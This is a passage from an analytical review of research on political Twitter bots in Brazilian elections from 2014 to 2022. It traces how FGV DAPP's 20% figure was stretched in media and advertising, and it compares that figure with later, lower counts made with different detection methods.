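Brazilian newspapers were already writing about political bots before FGV DAPP published its report in August 2017. *O Globo*, one of the country's largest, had covered a nine-country project at the Oxford Internet Institute that included Arnaudo's study of Brazil. Gorwa (2017) reproduced the opening of the article in *Robôs e ‘ciborgues’ estão influenciando a opinião pública, inclusive no Brasil*. The newspaper said the project had concluded that armies of bots repeating rumours can elect a president, a claim that went far beyond what anyone had measured.

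The Brazilian Report, an English-language news site, wrote in 2017 that bots had been especially active in the 2014 election, the impeachment and the general strike, the same three episodes FGV DAPP emphasised. It told readers who had recently discussed politics online that "the chances are high that you argued with a robot". FGV DAPP's percentages don't support this, even for the camps with the most bots. Bots at the time also mostly retweeted other accounts, and a script that only retweets can't argue with anyone.

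### How the 20% figure grew

In the first volume, FGV DAPP linked its figure of almost 20% to Neves's supporters in the second round of the 2014 election. By March 2018, it wrote of up to 20% "at key moments", without naming a camp. In September, Congresso em Foco and the advertising agency FCB Brasil launched Trending Botics, and the launch text on LBBOnline gave the share as nearly 20% of "all political discussions on social networks". After the election, LBBOnline wrote that bots "instigated" about 20% of such discussions, and an advertising award entry published by Love the Work (2019) repeated that claim.

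The original figure was an estimate for one camp on Twitter during part of the 2014 campaign. The changed wording applies it to everyone, treats it as a permanent feature of Brazilian politics, and extends it to Facebook and WhatsApp, where FGV DAPP had not counted bots. "Instigated" also suggests that bots started the discussions, although they mostly retweeted. The agency was promoting a tool for detecting bots, so it had a reason to prefer the broader claim.

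Trending Botics' own figure was much lower, at 3.4%. By the end of the campaign, it had examined more than 132 million tweets and attributed about 4.5 million of them to some 173,000 suspect accounts. LBBOnline printed these totals in the same article as the 20% claim and did not comment on the difference. Trending Botics used Botometer instead of the timing rule and counted the tweets that bots posted, not the interactions they provoked, so its lower figure doesn't refute FGV DAPP's. But it is a better estimate of how much of the whole Twitter discussion came from bots.

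Percentages in the monitor's daily results were also easy to misread. Congresso em Foco examined two hashtags on the last weekend of September 2018. It attributed to likely bots 14,050 of 93,085 tweets with #SomosBolsonaro17 ("we are Bolsonaro", with his ballot number) and 12,159 of 245,703 tweets with #EleNão ("not him"), which his opponents used. The shares were 15% and 5%, and the site reported a threefold difference. But the numbers of likely bot tweets were similar, and the shares differed mainly because #EleNão had far more tweets overall.

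In the week before the launch, Congresso em Foco had counted 406,742 bot messages about the candidates, from 38,789 accounts, and 68% of the messages named Bolsonaro. The count included both hostile and friendly messages, and people also discussed him a great deal, so the 68% isn't evidence that his side ran most of the bots. For the last debate before the first round, on 4 October, Congresso em Foco attributed to bots 17% of the use of the two leading hashtags, one of which promoted Bolsonaro's interview on a rival channel.

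In a 2018 article, the Wilson Center wrongly credited a "2017 study" by FGV with the findings about Russian-looking profile pictures and about campaigns and their contractors owning many of the websites that bots linked to. Both findings come from the second volume, which FGV DAPP dated 15 March 2018. The article called the connections tentative but left out FGV DAPP's statement that it had not identified any purchase of bots. Readers could easily conclude that the team had measured the bots and traced them to the campaigns in a single investigation.

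### FGV DAPP's later studies

The second volume previewed the next study, for which FGV DAPP had collected more than 730,000 tweets about political figures between 18 November and 17 December 2017. It reported that bots were already active in the main camps ten months before the vote. These tweets were probably the basis for FGV DAPP's 2018 volume on automated profiles and political actors. That volume's abstract called current strategies of online disinformation "as influential as ever", but counting automated accounts can't establish how influential those strategies are.

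Ruediger later gave figures from a database covering October to December 2017, which may overlap with the same collection. It contained 732 automated profiles, of which 102 had mentioned South American political figures. The team drew a line connecting a bot to a politician if the bot had mentioned that politician at least once, so insults and praise would produce the same line.

The same article presents FGV DAPP's study of foreign influence on the 2018 election. The team identified 232 profiles that had spread false stories about paedophilia and had also posted about Brazilian politics. Between 1 August and 26 September 2018, these profiles published 8,185 tweets in Portuguese on the subject. The team examined the last 400 tweets from each profile and found more than 40 languages. English, Spanish and Italian were the most common, Portuguese came sixth, and nearly 3% of the tweets were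 in Russian.

FGV DAPP found that 98 of the profiles had also discussed the German election, 87 the American election, 66 Brexit and 55 the French election. The most prominent accounts in their networks included the Russian state broadcaster RT, the Russian outlet Sputnik, politicians from Italy and the United States, and the YouTuber Paul Joseph Watson.

FGV DAPP took this as a sign of external attempts to influence the Brazilian debate. The best evidence for that is the profiles' history in other countries, since a typical Brazilian voter doesn't tweet about German elections. But people who follow conspiracy theories about paedophilia often take an interest in several countries, and people can share RT stories without direction from the Russian government. The team chose the profiles because they spread such stories, so at least some were likely to have international interests. The 40 languages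 are also weaker evidence than they seem if the team relied on Twitter's automatic language labels, which often misidentified short messages.

A second network favoured the PT. Between 14 and 24 August, FGV DAPP found 138 automated profiles, of which 117 were from Venezuela, 11 from Argentina, six from Cuba and four from Ecuador. Together they published 400 tweets, about three each, a tiny number in an election where a single televised debate produced 1.59 million mentions of the candidates in three hours. The larger group's 8,185 tweets, spread over eight weeks, equal only about half of one per cent of that evening's total.

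The catalogue title of FGV DAPP's *The state of disinformation* (2020) states that foreign networks "influenced" the electoral debate. The evidence supports the more modest wording in Ruediger's article, which refers to attempts to influence it. He concluded that Brazil needed to regulate online political debate more effectively, and that the parties and other political actors were responsible for this as well as the electoral courts.

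The next paper, *Bots and Brazil´s electoral legal system* (Ruediger, Liguori Filho and colleagues, 2019), dealt with the law. It started from the idea that people choose a candidate because they agree with the candidate's plans and record or because they like the candidate's personal qualities. False news can interfere with both reasons, and it can strengthen a voter's existing prejudices by supplying apparent evidence for them. Ruediger and his colleagues argued that false stories were not new but now circulated on a larger scale. Bots posing as people could give a story enough shares to bring it into mainstream discussion, whether or not it was true.

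This argument about how misinformation works adds no new measurement. It supports regulating distribution as well as content, because a rule against false statements would not cover a botnet that repeated true ones. How much regulating distribution would achieve depends on whether bots are what makes stories spread. The authors noted that real people also share false news, including on WhatsApp, and FGV DAPP's Twitter counts can't show how important bots were on WhatsApp.

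### From 22% to 3% in 2018

FGV DAPP continued to count bots during the 2018 campaign, and its results varied widely. The Wilson Center reported that bots had made more than 20% of the retweets about Lula or Bolsonaro on 22 and 23 June. Ruediger gave a maximum of 22% for political discussion in July, which may refer to the same count. For the first televised presidential debate, on 9 August, he reported about 3%. He wrote that the 3% and 22% figures came from the same method.

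The number of bots may not have fallen either. If bots produce 20,000 interactions a day and people produce 80,000, the bots' share is 20%. If a debate then raises the people's total to 640,000 and the bots' total stays the same, the bots' share drops to about 3%. Something like this probably happened in August, when people joking about the candidates formed the largest cluster on the interaction map, with 35.2% of the profiles. Such jokes bring in many users who don't usually tweet about politics.

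The figures also describe different things. "Up to 22%" is a maximum, perhaps for one candidate's supporters, while the 3% covers the whole debate. The 3% is better compared with the figure of more than 10% for the 2014 election, which probably came from the second-round debate. The share may have been lower in 2018 because Twitter had removed more bots, more people had joined the debate, or the campaigns had moved their efforts to WhatsApp. Any percentage for bots in Brazilian politics therefore needs to be given with the event, the group of users and the date it describes.

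FGV DAPP deserves credit for publishing the low result, since its previous reports had warned that bots would be a greater danger in 2018. Ruediger called the 3% low and did not try to make it sound alarming. The 3% figure attracted much less attention than the earlier 20%, which the promoters of Trending Botics used when it launched the following month.

### Congress and the electoral court

At a 2018 Wilson Center event where Ruediger spoke, the experts thought it nearly impossible to regulate bots before the election and considered public awareness the best available response. Ruediger asked for more than awareness when he spoke to a joint congressional inquiry on 27 November 2019. The inquiry was investigating the use of fake profiles in the 2018 elections, online attacks on democracy, cyberbullying and the grooming of children.

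According to FGV's *Study on use of bots on social networks*, the inquiry invited Ruediger because of his department's work on bots in the 2014 and 2018 elections. He presented the 2017 report, by then more than two years old, and urged the legislators to prepare for the 2020 municipal elections. He also mentioned demands for the TSE to act against disinformation and automated accounts, and for changes to Brazil's general data protection law.

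FGV said the 2017 report covered four cases with a significant presence of bots. If the team chose these events because it already suspected heavy automation, the percentages would be higher than for an ordinary political event. The low count from August 2018 would have been useful evidence for the inquiry, but FGV's account of the hearing doesn't mention it.

FGV does not mention any change to electoral rules that followed from Ruediger's evidence. The TSE's digital library has a copy of the second volume, so the court had access to the work, but this doesn't show that its judges relied on it. According to the Wilson Center, the court already prohibited official campaigns from using bots in 2018, so that prohibition can't have resulted from the hearing. The PT had already invoked similar rules in 2014. Showing that the reports influenced later rules would require a reference to them in a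 resolution, a judge's reasoning or the record of a consultation, not just a new rule soon after the hearing.

### Later counts by other researchers

Three studies allow a closer comparison with FGV DAPP's work. *When Machine Behavior Targets Future Voters* (Santini, Salles and Tucci, 2021) examines the first round of Rio de Janeiro's 2016 municipal election. *Bots, Elections, and Controversies* covers the presidential elections of 2018 and 2022, and *Echoes of Automation* (Bal and Pacheco, 2025) reuses much of the same data to study how the bots behaved. The last two studies used BotometerLite, a version of Botometer that scores accounts from 0 to 1 based only on their profiles.

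| Study | Tweets | Test for bots | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santini and colleagues | 152,372, August to October 2016 | Timing rule, plus at least 10% automated content | 5% of accounts and 13% of tweets |
| *Bots, Elections, and Controversies* | 437 million, August 2018 to March 2023 | BotometerLite score above 0.5 | Usually 15–20% of each day's accounts |
| Bal and Pacheco | 315 million, August 2018 to June 2022 | BotometerLite at 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 | Bots posted little original content |

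The Rio study is the most useful check on FGV DAPP because it used the timing rule and cited FGV DAPP as one of its sources for that rule. Santini and colleagues also required at least 10% of an account's content to be automated, excluded Twitter-verified accounts, and checked profiles by hand. They found 3,101 bots among 57,616 accounts.

They then examined the 61 most active bots and found that only 20 were political. Another 35 posted only links to traditional news sites. The remaining six belonged to real customers of TIM, a phone company, who had automated their accounts to earn call minutes by spreading its hashtags in a promotion. The two accounts that the bots mentioned most often, @c0nvey and @canaistvonline, were also unrelated to political content.

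Much of the automation that the timing rule finds may therefore have nothing to do with politics. The 20 political accounts posted about a third (1,319) of the 4,008 tweets from the most active group. If the same proportion held for all 3,101 bots, political bots would account for roughly 4% of the tweets in the data, not 13%. This is only an illustration, because the authors acknowledge that the 61 accounts are not a representative sample. Their collection may also contain more unrelated material than FGV DAPP's, because one search term was "Rio", which also means "river" and "I laugh" in Portuguese.

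Santini and colleagues went further, taking bot activity in Rio in 2016 as an indication that Bolsonaro's presidential campaign was already testing bots for 2018. Bolsonaro was not a candidate in Rio that year, though his son Flavio was running for mayor. Bots still retweeted Bolsonaro 302 times, and the accounts around him formed the largest and most closely connected network. The suspicion is reasonable, but 302 retweets in almost seven weeks is not many, and bots retweeted another candidate, Índio da Costa, 327 times. As with the Neves botnet, the retweets don't show who ordered them.

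The 15–20% in *Bots, Elections, and Controversies* is the share of accounts active on a given day that looked suspicious, so it doesn't support FGV DAPP's best-known figures, which are shares of interactions. The tests also differ, since BotometerLite ignores the time between posts. On some days after the first wave of the pandemic and after the 2022 election, more than half of the accounts scored above 0.5. The paper gives no overall estimate of the number of bots, and notes that the totals would change with a different threshold.

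Choosing a narrower subject can raise the share even further. The Rio Times reported on a study of #BolsonaroDay on 15 March 2020, when the president's supporters held street rallies. Santini and Isabela Kalil attributed 55% of the hashtag's 1.2 million posts to 23,500 automated accounts. People who want to promote a hashtag will concentrate bots on it, so this figure is plausible for a single hashtag but would be a very poor estimate for Brazilian politics as a whole.

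Bal and Pacheco's results raise a problem for any count that relies mainly on retweets. Among accounts that scored at least 0.9, replies rose from about 25% of posts to nearly 80% after the 2018 election. Among human users, the share stayed between 20% and 40%. If bots shift from retweeting allies to replying to strangers, a retweet count will show a decline even when the bots are just as active. However, the rise was most pronounced at this strict threshold, and people who reply to politicians very often may also score highly.

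They also compared what bots and people wrote about in October 2018, using a program that groups words that often appear together. They concluded that the bots concentrated on Bolsonaro, while people discussed more candidates and issues. The examples they printed are less one-sided. One of the five bot topics was the campaign of Fernando Haddad, the PT candidate, and Bolsonaro's name was prominent in two of the five human topics. This fits FGV DAPP's earlier claim that bots worked for more than one side, although the topics aren't enough to tell how many bots worked for each.
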